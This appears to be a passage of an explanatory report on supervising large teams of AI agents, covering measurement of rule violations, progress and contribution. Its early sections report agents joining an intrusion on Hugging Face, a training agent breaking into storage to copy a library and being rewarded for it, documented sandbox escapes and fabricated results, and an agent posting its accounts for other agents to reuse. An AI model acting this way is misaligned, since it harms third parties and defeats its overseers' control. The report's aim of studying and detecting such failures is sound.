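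The stricter procedure can waste a lot of work on false alarms. If it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 agents that kept to the rules, and these errors are independent, a team of 1,000 such agents would set off at least one false alarm in 63% of its runs.

### People who investigate with the help of models

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the best available example of what people can find out after a large team of agents has broken its rules. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 run records with the agents' unedited reasoning. They searched this material with agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used around $400,000 of computing and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and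 the investigators then checked what they could by hand.

To check how complete the run records were, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but the records covered a bit over 90% of it because most had gaps. An operator could use the same method wherever two systems have recorded the same events.

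The way OpenAI selected the records also affected what the investigators could conclude. It first supplied about 285 records, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators could use these to study how agents attacked Hugging Face, but not to work out what share of the agents on the board took part. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 records that it had found by searching for contact with the board. Some of these overlapped with the first set. The investigators revised their report substantially after each return visit.

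The investigators acknowledge that they had to rely heavily on their analysis agents. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading, so the account may be too charitable. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they cannot rule out that it misled them. They believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, but no person could have read that much in six days.

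OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. It chose the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators state that they noted every important removal. They took no payment. They could not run the model behind most of the attack, and they were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards or trace how training produced the behaviour.

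METR had wanted a more extensive investigation. Its proposal, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, would let outside researchers run the models themselves, question staff and search the training data. METR thought a full investigation might take weeks or months. It had already documented 44 incidents at four companies, such as agents escaping their sandboxes or fabricating results.

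OpenAI's own report describes a case from training in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way more and more often during one of the training runs behind the July model. The outside investigators didn't check these findings.

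### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that all these checks find nothing wrong with the converter team. If *p* is the probability that a run contains a violation, the probability that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still compatible with *n* clean runs, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability equals 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

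The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean runs, violations could still occur in up to 3% of runs. It takes about 3,000 clean runs to show that violations occur in fewer than one run in 1,000.

A small number of clean runs can't rule out a high violation rate, as AISI's figures show. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining 44 runs were clean, which gives an upper bound of about 7% on the share of runs with violations. But those runs were split among five models, so the bound for each model is higher. A model with nine clean runs could still commit violations in up to 28% of its runs.

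Even these bounds hold only if the runs were independent, and at least some were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The formula also holds only if the reviewers notice every violation. If they catch only a share *d* of the runs that contain one, the bound rises to 3/(*dn*). For example, if they miss half of those runs, the bound after 100 apparently clean runs is 6%. An operator can estimate *d* by planting violations in some run records and counting how many the reviewers find, though real violations may be harder to spot than planted ones.

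Large teams need very reliable members. If each of 1,000 agents breaks a rule with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the probability that none of them breaks a rule is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise this to 99%, each agent's probability of breaking a rule has to fall to about one in 100,000. Demonstrating that would take around 300 runs of the entire team with no violations.

In July, the agents were far from independent. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. When violations spread like this, the same average rate can produce a very different pattern. A team of 1,000 agents might follow the rules in 999 runs out of 1,000 and all break them in the remaining one. The average is still 0.001 per agent, but the operator sees a nearly perfect record before that run.

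An operator who wants to know how a team behaves under pressure also has to include some impossible tasks in the trial runs. Nearly all the tasks discussed on the board were ones that no model had solved, so clean runs on solvable tasks would have given OpenAI little warning.

### Safety cases

It is impractical to run a thousand-agent team hundreds of times to show that it is safe, so an operator also needs reasons to expect good behaviour. Industries with dangerous equipment collect such reasons in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

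For the converter team, the main claim might be that the agents can't send data to outsiders. Supporting claims, each with its own evidence, could be that the sandbox has no internet connection, that every package was copied in beforehand, and that a team of strong models failed to find a way out. A critic can then attack one step, for instance by pointing out that the models searched for only an hour.

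OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

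The guidelines cover only this stage of training, so they wouldn't apply to a finished product such as a commercial coding team. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts they would be enough but thinks carrying them out in full would greatly improve on current practice. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. Its own Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, with oversight from a board committee. This internal review is weaker than review by an outside body with the power to refuse.

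A safety case is an argument about what agents will probably do, so the operator still has to check what they did. It can also overstate how much protection several safeguards provide, because safeguards that share a weakness fail together, as do judges built on the same model. OpenAI's package server was a shared weakness because it gave the agents access to both the internet and one another.

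## Measuring progress before the task is finished

Carlini spent almost $20,000 over two weeks on his compiler. An operator spending that much can't wait until the end to learn whether the agents are making progress. While the agents work, the operator has to decide whether to stop them, move them to another part of the task or add more. Those decisions depend on how much of the task is done and how much remains.

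Most of the things a harness can easily count are measures of activity rather than progress. Carlini reports nearly 2,000 agent sessions and 100,000 lines of code, but he needed a test, building Linux 6.9, to show what they had achieved. When his agents were overwriting each other's fixes to the same kernel bug, every discarded fix would still have added to a count of messages, saved changes or lines written.

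The two formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem show that line count is a poor measure of progress. The 1,000 agents in the November run wrote a proof one seventh as long as the September team's. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they also used a third as many output tokens (word fragments). An operator who counted lines would have credited the September team with seven times as much progress toward the same theorem. Even verified results can go unused. Anthropic reports that the September agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them.

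Teams also repeat themselves, and a measure of activity would count the repeated steps. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a single agent and six kinds of team on 45 command-line tasks, and had GPT-5.5 judge whether each step advanced the overall goal. The teams went off track two to five times as often as the single agent, nearly always by repeating something an agent had already tried.

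Agents working alone tend to leave checking until late. In 193 single-agent runs on the same tasks, verification made up at most 14% of the agents' output and peaked near the end. Runs in the top third by amount of verification passed 74% of the time, compared with 36% for the bottom third. This may be partly because a run that is going well has more to verify, but either way, a check near the end leaves little time for repairs.

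### A graph of theorem statements

The September team organised its work with Prove2Me. Prove2Me splits a large proof into pieces that agents can finish separately (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026).

The platform stores each theorem statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can change a statement after publishing it. An agent can submit a complete proof or a *proof-sketch*, which derives the theorem from other statements on the platform, including unproved ones. Lean checks the derivation. The unproved statements become open tasks, and other agents can work on them without loading the original theorem. If one is still too hard, an agent can write a sketch for it as well.

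A graph links each theorem to the statements it depends on. A theorem counts as proved once it has at least one accepted proof whose imported statements all count as proved. So when an agent proves a lemma, every theorem that lacked only that lemma also counts as proved. Agents can look up which unproved statements are ready for work.

Anthropic's earlier attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem had no such graph. The agents had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), the project page of the Columbia University lab behind the platform, reports that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work. Chen and colleagues also describe a general problem with letting agents fill gaps in shared files. The agents' edits interfere with one another, and a change to one lemma can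 force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's non-boilerplate lines.

The failed attempts and the September success were not a controlled comparison, and Chen and colleagues concede the same about their own case studies. In one, six agents wrote 151,000 lines of Lean in 13 days to formalize a textbook. Another group had used 30,000 agents to write 130,000 lines for a different textbook. The six agents had Prove2Me, but they also ran on newer models.

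The graph has two weaknesses as a measure of progress. An accepted sketch can rest on a false lemma, and disproving that lemma can move the team forward even though it removes an apparent route to the goal. Both happened in a project on the Sensitivity Conjecture, a theorem about high-dimensional cubes. One agent built a sketch on a lemma that another agent then disproved. The first agent added the missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

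A sketch can also fail to make the problem any easier. An agent could derive a theorem from two statements, one trivial and the other as hard as the theorem itself. Lean would accept the sketch, someone would soon prove the trivial statement, and the graph would show one of two subgoals complete.

Prove2Me therefore has *milestones*, important lemmas that the project leader selects, usually from the source paper or textbook. The leader has to confirm each milestone's Lean statement individually, with the help of an agent that translates it back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original. Fixing the statements in advance also keeps two agents from formalizing the same lemma in incompatible ways.

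### Milestones and progress rates

If an operator can list the intermediate results before the run, the simplest measure is the share of them that the team has reached. AgentBoard, a benchmark that Chang Ma and colleagues published in 2024, defines a *progress rate* this way. With K subgoals g₁ to g_K, the rate after step t is

r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) Σₖ f(sᵢ, gₖ).

Here sᵢ is the state after step i, and f is 1 if that state satisfies the subgoal and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the converter team has five milestones: headings, tables, footnotes, images and links. When the first three work, the rate is 60%. Because the formula takes the best state so far, the rate stays at 60% even if a later change breaks the tables. That suits a benchmark comparing how far different agents got, but an operator also needs to know what share of the milestones work now.

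MultiAgentBench, which Kunlun Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, credits individual agents with milestones. If agent j contributed to n_j of M milestones, its score is n_j/M, and the team's score is the average over its N agents:

(1/N) Σⱼ n_j/M.

This average measures participation more than progress. If five agents each reach a different one of the converter's five milestones, the team scores 20% even though the work is complete. It would score 100% only if all five agents had contributed to every milestone. An operator can better decide whether to stop the run by counting the milestones the team has reached, and can use the individual scores to find agents that contribute nothing.

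### Ledgers and stall detection

A progress rate that stops rising doesn't explain why the team is stuck. To help find the reason, the lead agent in Magentic-One, a multi-agent system that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, keeps two written records. The task ledger lists the known facts, the facts the team still has to look up or work out, the lead's guesses and its plan. After each step, the lead records in a progress ledger whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do.

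A counter goes up each time a step repeats earlier work or makes no progress. Once the counter passes a small limit, the lead agent revises its facts, reviews what went wrong and writes a new plan.

Shen and colleagues found that nearly all the off-track steps arose through repetition, which supports asking about it. But one of their six teams had a lead modelled on Magentic-One, so a ledger alone does not prevent repetition. The lead's answers are also self-reports, often based on reports from other agents. A harness can supplement them with mechanical checks, such as whether any file or test result has changed in the last hour.

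A sensitive stall detector will interrupt useful work. Suppose the lead agent replans after judging three steps in a row to be stalled, and it wrongly judges one in ten productive steps that way. If these errors are independent, the chance that it replans needlessly at least once in 1,000 productive steps is about 60%. Requiring more stalled steps before replanning prevents most of these interruptions but leaves a team that really is stuck running for longer.

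On the website pequalnp.com, volunteers' agents try to prove lemmas related to the P versus NP question. According to Infobae's *Crean una herramienta matemática que funciona en tiempo real resolviendo problemas* (2026), an agent can reserve a lemma for up to six hours but has to renew the reservation every 45 minutes. Renewing shows only that the agent is still running. An agent that fails has to release the lemma and explain whether a hypothesis looks too weak or the statement looks false. The next agent can use this explanation in its own attempt.

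### The November run: 60 statements and 1,000 agents

For the November proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic gave a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers a list of milestones consisting of 59 intermediate statements and the theorem itself. More than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on a single machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power, so each agent had its own virtual machine. The agents shared a database and a Git repository, where a grader checked every submitted proof.

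*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* reports that the lead created five database tables in the first ten minutes, for handing out tasks, publishing plans, exchanging notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. Together the tables did much of what Prove2Me had done in September, so the team managed without that platform but still needed a shared record of its state. The agents wrote the entries themselves, so only the grader's verdicts counted as evidence that a statement was proved.

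The lead first assigned 16 or 17 agents to each statement. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three. The lead then set aside 47 statements that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved almost everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. (The 47 have nothing to do with the 47 lemmas that Anthropic supplied at the start.)

An operator who assumed that the team would keep up its pace would have badly underestimated how long it needed.

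| Time since the start | Statements proved | Total time predicted from the pace so far |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 3 of 60 (5%) | 9 hours |
| 70 to 97 minutes | 13 of 60 (22%) | 5.4 to 7.5 hours |
| 28.7 hours | 60 of 60 (100%) | – |

The second row gives a range because the 70 minutes may or may not include the first 27. Either way, the run took about four to five times as long as predicted. The early pace was a poor guide to the rest because the lead had sensibly put the easiest statements first.

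The share also gives every statement the same weight. The hardest statement to prove was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof relies. When the team had proved almost everything else, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They built a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and finished the theorem 28.4 hours into the project. Lean accepted the final proof 18 minutes later. With only Langlands–Tunnell and Fermat's theorem left, the share would have been 58 of 60, or 97%. If the team had reached that point after 20 hours, a projection from its average pace would have given another 41 minutes, but the work would have taken almost nine more hours.

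Giving hard statements more weight would help if the operator could estimate their difficulty, but the agents' own estimates were far too pessimistic. One agent put the chance of finishing Langlands–Tunnell at under 1%, and the team finished it. A single success can't refute such an estimate, but the team proved all 47 of the statements it had set aside, which is better evidence that the agents were too pessimistic. Helpers judging how far their own small groups would get may not have considered what 750 agents could do together.

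The percentage of subtasks finished is an unreliable measure of progress because the number of subtasks grows during the work. If agents have finished 1,000 of 1,200 subtasks and then split some of the rest into 800 smaller ones, the percentage drops from 83% to 50%, although they have lost no work and may understand the problem better.

The rate at which work creates more work is more useful. If each subtask leads on average to b new ones, every open subtask will require

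1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b)

subtasks in total, counting itself, as long as b is below 1. That is two subtasks if b is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. If b is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value, and the operator can't predict an end. A falling b is therefore a good sign even while the list of open subtasks is still growing. Past values may mislead, however, because the subtasks that agents leave until last tend to be the hardest.

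The harness also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going. These helped guard against stopping too early but did not reflect its progress. Whether to continue depends on the chance of success, the value of the result and the cost of the remaining work. If the 1% estimate had been right, continuing would have made sense only if a finished proof was worth more than 100 times that cost.

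### When local improvements add up

Progress on every part of a task doesn't guarantee progress on the whole. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) works out conditions under which the guarantee holds. In its model, each agent owns one part of a shared solution, and a loss measures how bad the whole solution is. In every round, the agents look for better versions of their own parts while the other parts stay fixed. A verifier computes the loss for each proposal, and a coordinator merges proposals that cannot interfere with one another, so the shared solution never gets worse.

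The result depends on three assumptions:

- Each agent receives a *correction*, information about how its changes affect the other parts, and the error in this information is limited.
- On average, an agent's search finds at least a fraction q of the improvement that seems available to it.
- Whenever the solution isn't optimal, the improvements that agents could make alone add up to at least a fraction μ of the *gap*, the difference between the current loss and the lowest possible one.

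If the gap is Δ₀ at the start, its expected value after K rounds is then at most

(1 − α)ᴷ Δ₀ + (B/α)[1 − (1 − α)ᴷ], where α = μq/κ.

Here κ is the number of groups the coordinator has to divide the parts into so that no two parts in the same group can interfere. B comes from errors in the corrections and is zero if they are exact. The bound shrinks each round toward a floor of B/α, which longer searches by the individual agents can't remove. With the values measured in one of the experiments (μ = 0.43, q about two thirds and κ = 3), α is just under 0.1. With exact corrections, the bound would then halve about every seven rounds.

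The third assumption also gives a measure of progress. The gap can't exceed the total improvement still available to individual agents, divided by μ. If μ is 0.43 and the agents could reduce the loss by at most 4.3 in total, the solution is within 10 points of the best possible one, even if nobody knows what the best one is.

A plan freezes when no agent finds a way to improve its own part. If all the assumptions hold and the agents search thoroughly with exact corrections, a frozen plan is optimal. A plan can freeze too early if only a joint change would improve it, as when two program modules share an interface and have to change together. It can also freeze because the agents lack corrections and believe their parts are finished.

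Ilin and Richtárik tested this with nine robots on a grid. Three agents running on the model GPT-OSS-120B each planned routes for three of the robots. The loss was the sum of the robots' arrival times plus 100 points per collision. A plan counted as safe if every robot arrived without a collision.

| Method | Safe runs | Mean final gap (map 1 / map 2) | Mean search time in seconds (map 1 / map 2) |
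|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for all nine robots | 39 of 40 | 12.0 / 19.5 | 613 / 538 |
| Three such agents in parallel | 37 of 40 | 18.9 / 21.6 | 326 / 326 |
| Team, one proposal accepted per round | 40 of 40 | 5.9 / 7.2 | 481 / 482 |
| Team, best checked combination accepted | 40 of 40 | 5.4 / 12.8 | 340 / 310 |
| Team, all proposals merged unchecked | 39 of 40 | 5.0 / 10.1 | 601 / 424 |
| Team without corrections | 2 of 20 | 313.1 / 181.4 | 326 / 178 |

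The last row matters most for measuring progress. Without corrections, agents received no information about the other agents' robots. In 13 of the 20 runs, every agent soon found the shortest routes that kept its own robots from colliding with each other, and the plan stopped changing while robots of different agents still collided. On the first map, the final gap would have averaged only 3.1 points if collisions had carried no penalty. A progress measure based on each agent's own goal would have shown nearly perfect results for plans that could not work.

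The formula's upper bound was much higher than the gap measured in experiments. On a larger task with 18 robots and six agents, the bound on the final gap was 396, while the actual average was 13. A version that accounted for how well the proposals combined in each round lowered the bound to 50. The language-model experiments also covered only one model and two maps.

Ilin and Richtárik first wanted to use software but switched to robots, partly because nobody knows the best possible program, so they couldn't have measured how far a team was from it. The same problem affects most work operators would like to give to agents.

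### Milestones in research and writing

No program can compute F for the converter's manual. An operator could still set milestones, such as an outline, a draft of every chapter, a clear explanation of every feature and a review of each chapter. A program can confirm that the drafts exist, but a person or a model has to judge whether the explanations are clear. MultiAgentBench uses a language model to detect when agents have reached a milestone, including in tasks where they write a research proposal.

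A judge that checks the same unclear explanations after every round may eventually accept some by mistake. If accepted milestones stay accepted, the progress rate then rises even though the agents have improved nothing. An operator can limit this effect by having the judge recheck accepted milestones and lowering the progress rate if any fail.

Even if every milestone is judged correctly, the parts may conflict with each other. Each chapter may be clear by itself while two chapters use different names for the same setting, or a later chapter relies on an installation step that the first one omits. As with the robots, each agent would treat its part as finished, and the conflict would appear only when somebody used the parts together.

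A research problem may have no list of milestones that leads to the goal. Anthropic could give its agents 59 intermediate statements because mathematicians already had a proof of Fermat's theorem. Nobody has such a list for P versus NP. According to Infobae, the agents on pequalnp.com have proved basic lemmas, and a live page shows active agents, recent verifier runs and messages. The lemmas may all be correct and still bring the answer no closer, since nobody knows which lemmas a solution would need.

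Counting completed problems has similar limits. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a site that reported 2,616 open problems solved within days of its launch. According to the site, some agents validly proved questions that had been stated incorrectly, and these results are listed in a separate category.

Milestones can also undervalue useful failures. An experiment that rules out a promising explanation may save a research team weeks, though it completes no step in the original plan. A lead agent can record in its ledger what the team has ruled out and revise the plan, but someone still has to judge whether the new plan is better than the old one.

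For the manual, the operator can avoid some of these problems by testing the whole draft at regular intervals. Before the run, the operator could choose 20 files to convert, without telling the agents which ones, and later ask a newcomer to convert them using only the current draft. If newcomers succeed with eight files on Monday and eight on Thursday, the 150 pages the agents added in between probably haven't helped much. With only 20 files, a rise from eight to ten could easily be chance. Each test also needs a different person, because anyone who has taken it before has already practiced on the files.

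## Checking whether agents cooperated, and in the way intended

If a newcomer converts all 20 files with the draft manual, the operator knows that the manual works, but not whether the job needed a hundred agents or whether the reviewers read the chapters they approved. To learn whether working together helped, the operator must compare the group with a single agent. To find out who contributed or caused a failure, the operator must estimate how each agent affected the result. Judging whether the agents cooperated as intended requires evidence of how they treated one another's work.

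### Comparing a team with a single agent

The operator can give the same task to one agent and compare the scores, but the comparison is fair only if both sides get the same amount of time or computing. A hundred agents working for six hours can use up to a hundred times as much computing as one agent working for six hours. A comparison over equal hours therefore shows whether a team helps when time is short, but the operator needs to match tokens to find out whether the team made better use of the computing than one agent would have.

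Zhan and colleagues kept time equal in their comparison, giving their Agensh teams six hours for each of the five hardest ProgramBench tasks, including the pandoc rebuild described earlier.

| Agents | Hidden tests passed, mean of five tasks | Hidden tests passed, pandoc only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
| 8 | 20.68% | – |
| 32 | 26.52% | – |
| 128 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.06% |

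The single agent may have lost because it used much less compute. Based on the harness's launch schedule, the team of 128 had almost 120 times as many agent-hours, and the team of 1,024 had about 800 times as many. The experiment didn't include a single agent that used as many tokens as a team, so it can't show whether one agent would have caught up. The single agent didn't lose by stopping early, because the harness prompted it to look for new work whenever it tried to finish.

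The advantage in speed is clearer. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests after 30 minutes. A team of 32 needed 60 minutes to reach 30%, a team of 8 needed 90 minutes, and the single agent had not reached it after two hours.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on the model's abilities and risks, covers teams of one to 100 agents. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to 10. After two hours, the team of 100 was far ahead of the teams of 10 and 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. The newsletter also cites an estimate by Toby Ord of Oxford University, who uses a formula from economics in which N workers get as much done as N^λ perfectly coordinated workers. He puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so 100 agents would get as much done as 10 to 25 perfectly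 coordinated ones.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of cooperation from that of extra computing. They trained a model to act as a "CEO" agent and as up to eight specialists that the CEO can hire. They compared the full team with three alternatives: an ordinary single agent, a single agent that could not submit until it had written as many tokens as the team, and eight agents that never communicated, with a copy of the model picking one of their answers.

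| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, as many tokens as the team | Eight separate agents | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 37.0% |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (web research) | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.6% |

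On the benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary single agent, giving the single agent more tokens recovered about four fifths of the gain. Across 14 benchmarks, the team scored on average less than a point higher than the eight separate agents. The separate agents did best on tasks such as web research, where at least one of the eight often succeeds and the selector can recognise the successful attempt. The team did best on work that has to be divided, but its main advantage was again speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens, and a little over half as long as the separate agents.

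The comparison may be biased in the team's favor. About 90% of the tokens in training came from team runs, so the model had little training in working alone, and Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a similar model for solo work. Two other models, which had no training in this harness, each did worse as a team of eight than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

Some evidence suggests that teams of agents can do more than save time. Understanding AI describes a September paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams scored higher than individual agents on certain benchmarks, even when the individual agents had plenty of time and resources. The single agent failed one task completely.

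Teams may do worse when they deal with a person. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared one customer-service agent with a team of three on τ²-bench. In the team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another had sole access to the database, and a third advised on company policy. The researchers capped the team's output tokens for each conversation, basing the cap on the single agent's use.

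The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the study's validity checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, the team scored 28 points lower on average (95% confidence interval: 12 to 44 points). An earlier rule of thumb predicted that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, but in the two combinations where it predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the ceiling, the team at best matched the single agent, and it then used 5.5 times as many tokens.

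Part of the loss came from how the researchers built the team. The planner never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had planned to fix such a fault and rerun the study. They built the fix but didn't repeat the full experiment with it, which they disclose as a deviation from their plan. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this particular team than against teams in general. They also depend on the simulated customer. When a different model played the customer, the tie became a 10-point gain for the team.

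Comparing a team with a single agent at equal output tokens also misses some of the team's cost, because it doesn't count the tokens they read. In the pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, and members of a team read much of the same text again. An operator who pays for input tokens should compare total costs.

### The 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI made no such comparison for its most famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time, according to the equations that describe its flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that it can, and that the group of agents that found this answer had about 10,000 members working at once. The agents on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, and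 they had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The company's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Zarov and colleagues note that nobody attempted a single-agent run, so it is unknown how much using multiple agents contributed to the result. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, thinks it contributed little. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, giving most of the credit to the new model. He also had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't checked because such runs are expensive. Brown's 10% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, though he knows the system far better than outsiders do.

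Giving a single agent the same number of tokens would be impractical, because it would need 82 years to write 130 billion at 50 tokens per second, the speed that Zarov and colleagues assume in their calculations. OpenAI could instead try smaller teams, or 10,000 agents that never communicate. The second test would be unusually clean, because Lean could identify a correct formal proof and no model would have to choose among the answers. There is already one hint that a smaller team can accomplish a lot, since nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related open question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

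Even a perfect comparison of team sizes would not account for what the researchers contributed. OpenAI's researchers gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents from other problems and showed them the Euler solution. They switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through, and used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to other groups. The group that found the proof had received such help.

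### Who contributed

Suppose three agents write code for the document converter, and together they pass 80 tests. A's code and B's code each pass the same 60 tests, and C's code passes 20 others. An agent's *leave-one-out contribution* is the amount by which the score would fall without it:

v(N) − v(N without i),

where N is the whole team and v(S) is the score of a group S. Without A, the team still passes the 60 tests thanks to B, so A's contribution is 0. B's is 0 for the same reason, and C's is 20. An operator who took the zeros as a reason to dismiss both A and B would lose 60 tests.

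The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, takes the average over all n! orders in which n agents could join the team:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(agents before i, plus i) − v(agents before i)].

A joins before B in half of the orders, adding 60 tests, and after B in the other half, adding none. Its Shapley value is therefore 30, and so is B's. C always adds 20. The values sum to 80, the team's score, whereas the leave-one-out contributions sum to only 20.

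The choice between leave-one-out and the Shapley value depends on the operator's decision. Leave-one-out is the right measure for saving money by dropping one agent. The Shapley value is better for dividing credit, because it still credits A and B when both did the same useful work.

The example is easy because the operator can test each agent's code separately. In most teams, agents build on one another's work, and B might have chosen a different part of the task if A had been absent, so the operator has to run the team again without A. For the 1,024 agents that rebuilt pandoc, leave-one-out would take another 1,024 six-hour runs. Exact Shapley values require a score for every possible group of agents: 8 groups for three agents, 1,024 for ten and more than 10³⁰⁰ for a thousand. An operator can estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which agents could join the team, but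 each order still takes up to one run per agent.

A team's score also varies from run to run, which makes it harder to detect what one agent contributes. The team of 128 beat the single agent by 9.47 points, an average of about 0.075 points for each additional agent. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of two points, detecting a 0.075-point difference takes almost 6,000 runs with a given agent and as many without it.

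It is more practical to estimate the contribution of a whole group, such as all the reviewers or the second half of the team. On JobBench, allowing the CEO to hire two specialists added 8.9 points, the next two added 3.9, and the last four together added 2.8. An operator could use these figures to decide how many agents are worth paying for without knowing what any one of them did.

Counting activity takes even less effort but can be badly misleading. As Zarov and colleagues trained their model, its CEOs increasingly hired a lead engineer, who wrote the core of the program. Leads spent 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists, so this measure would rank the lead as the least cooperative member even though everyone else relied on it.

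### Who caused a failure

MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025), sorts failures into fourteen kinds, based on more than 1,600 run records. These fall into three groups, which Zarov and colleagues summarise as faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work. An operator can use such a list to see that a team often stops too early, but to repair a particular run, they also need to find the agent and the step where it went wrong.

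The visible failure is often far from the cause. *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with a school math problem. Ducks lay 16 eggs a day, their owner eats three and bakes with four, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The first agent to subtract reports that five eggs remain after breakfast, instead of 13. The next agent and the one that should calculate the earnings both return nothing. An operator who looked only at the final step would blame the earnings agent instead of the one that made the subtraction error.

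VeriLA gives each kind of agent its own verifier. People write down what the agent should do and which criteria its output must meet. The verifier combines a model judge's scores on these criteria with measures of the agent's uncertainty and its position in the plan. It learns from examples that people labelled as successes or failures. The system then aggregates the verifiers' verdicts, for instance by taking the lowest, to predict whether the whole task failed.

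This suits a team with a fixed plan. The plans in the study averaged 2.5 to 5.6 steps, depending on the type of problem, and Sung and colleagues removed invalid plans by hand. When a hundred agents rewrite one another's code for hours, there is no fixed chain of inputs and outputs to follow.

Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, uses failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Models have improved since, but the judge Sauron's low scores on TRAIL show that the problem remains hard.

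Some failures have no decisive step. If A and B each introduce a bug that stops the converter from starting, fixing only one of the bugs still leaves it unable to start. Under Who&When's definition, neither agent made the decisive error, just as neither had a leave-one-out contribution when both passed the same 60 tests.

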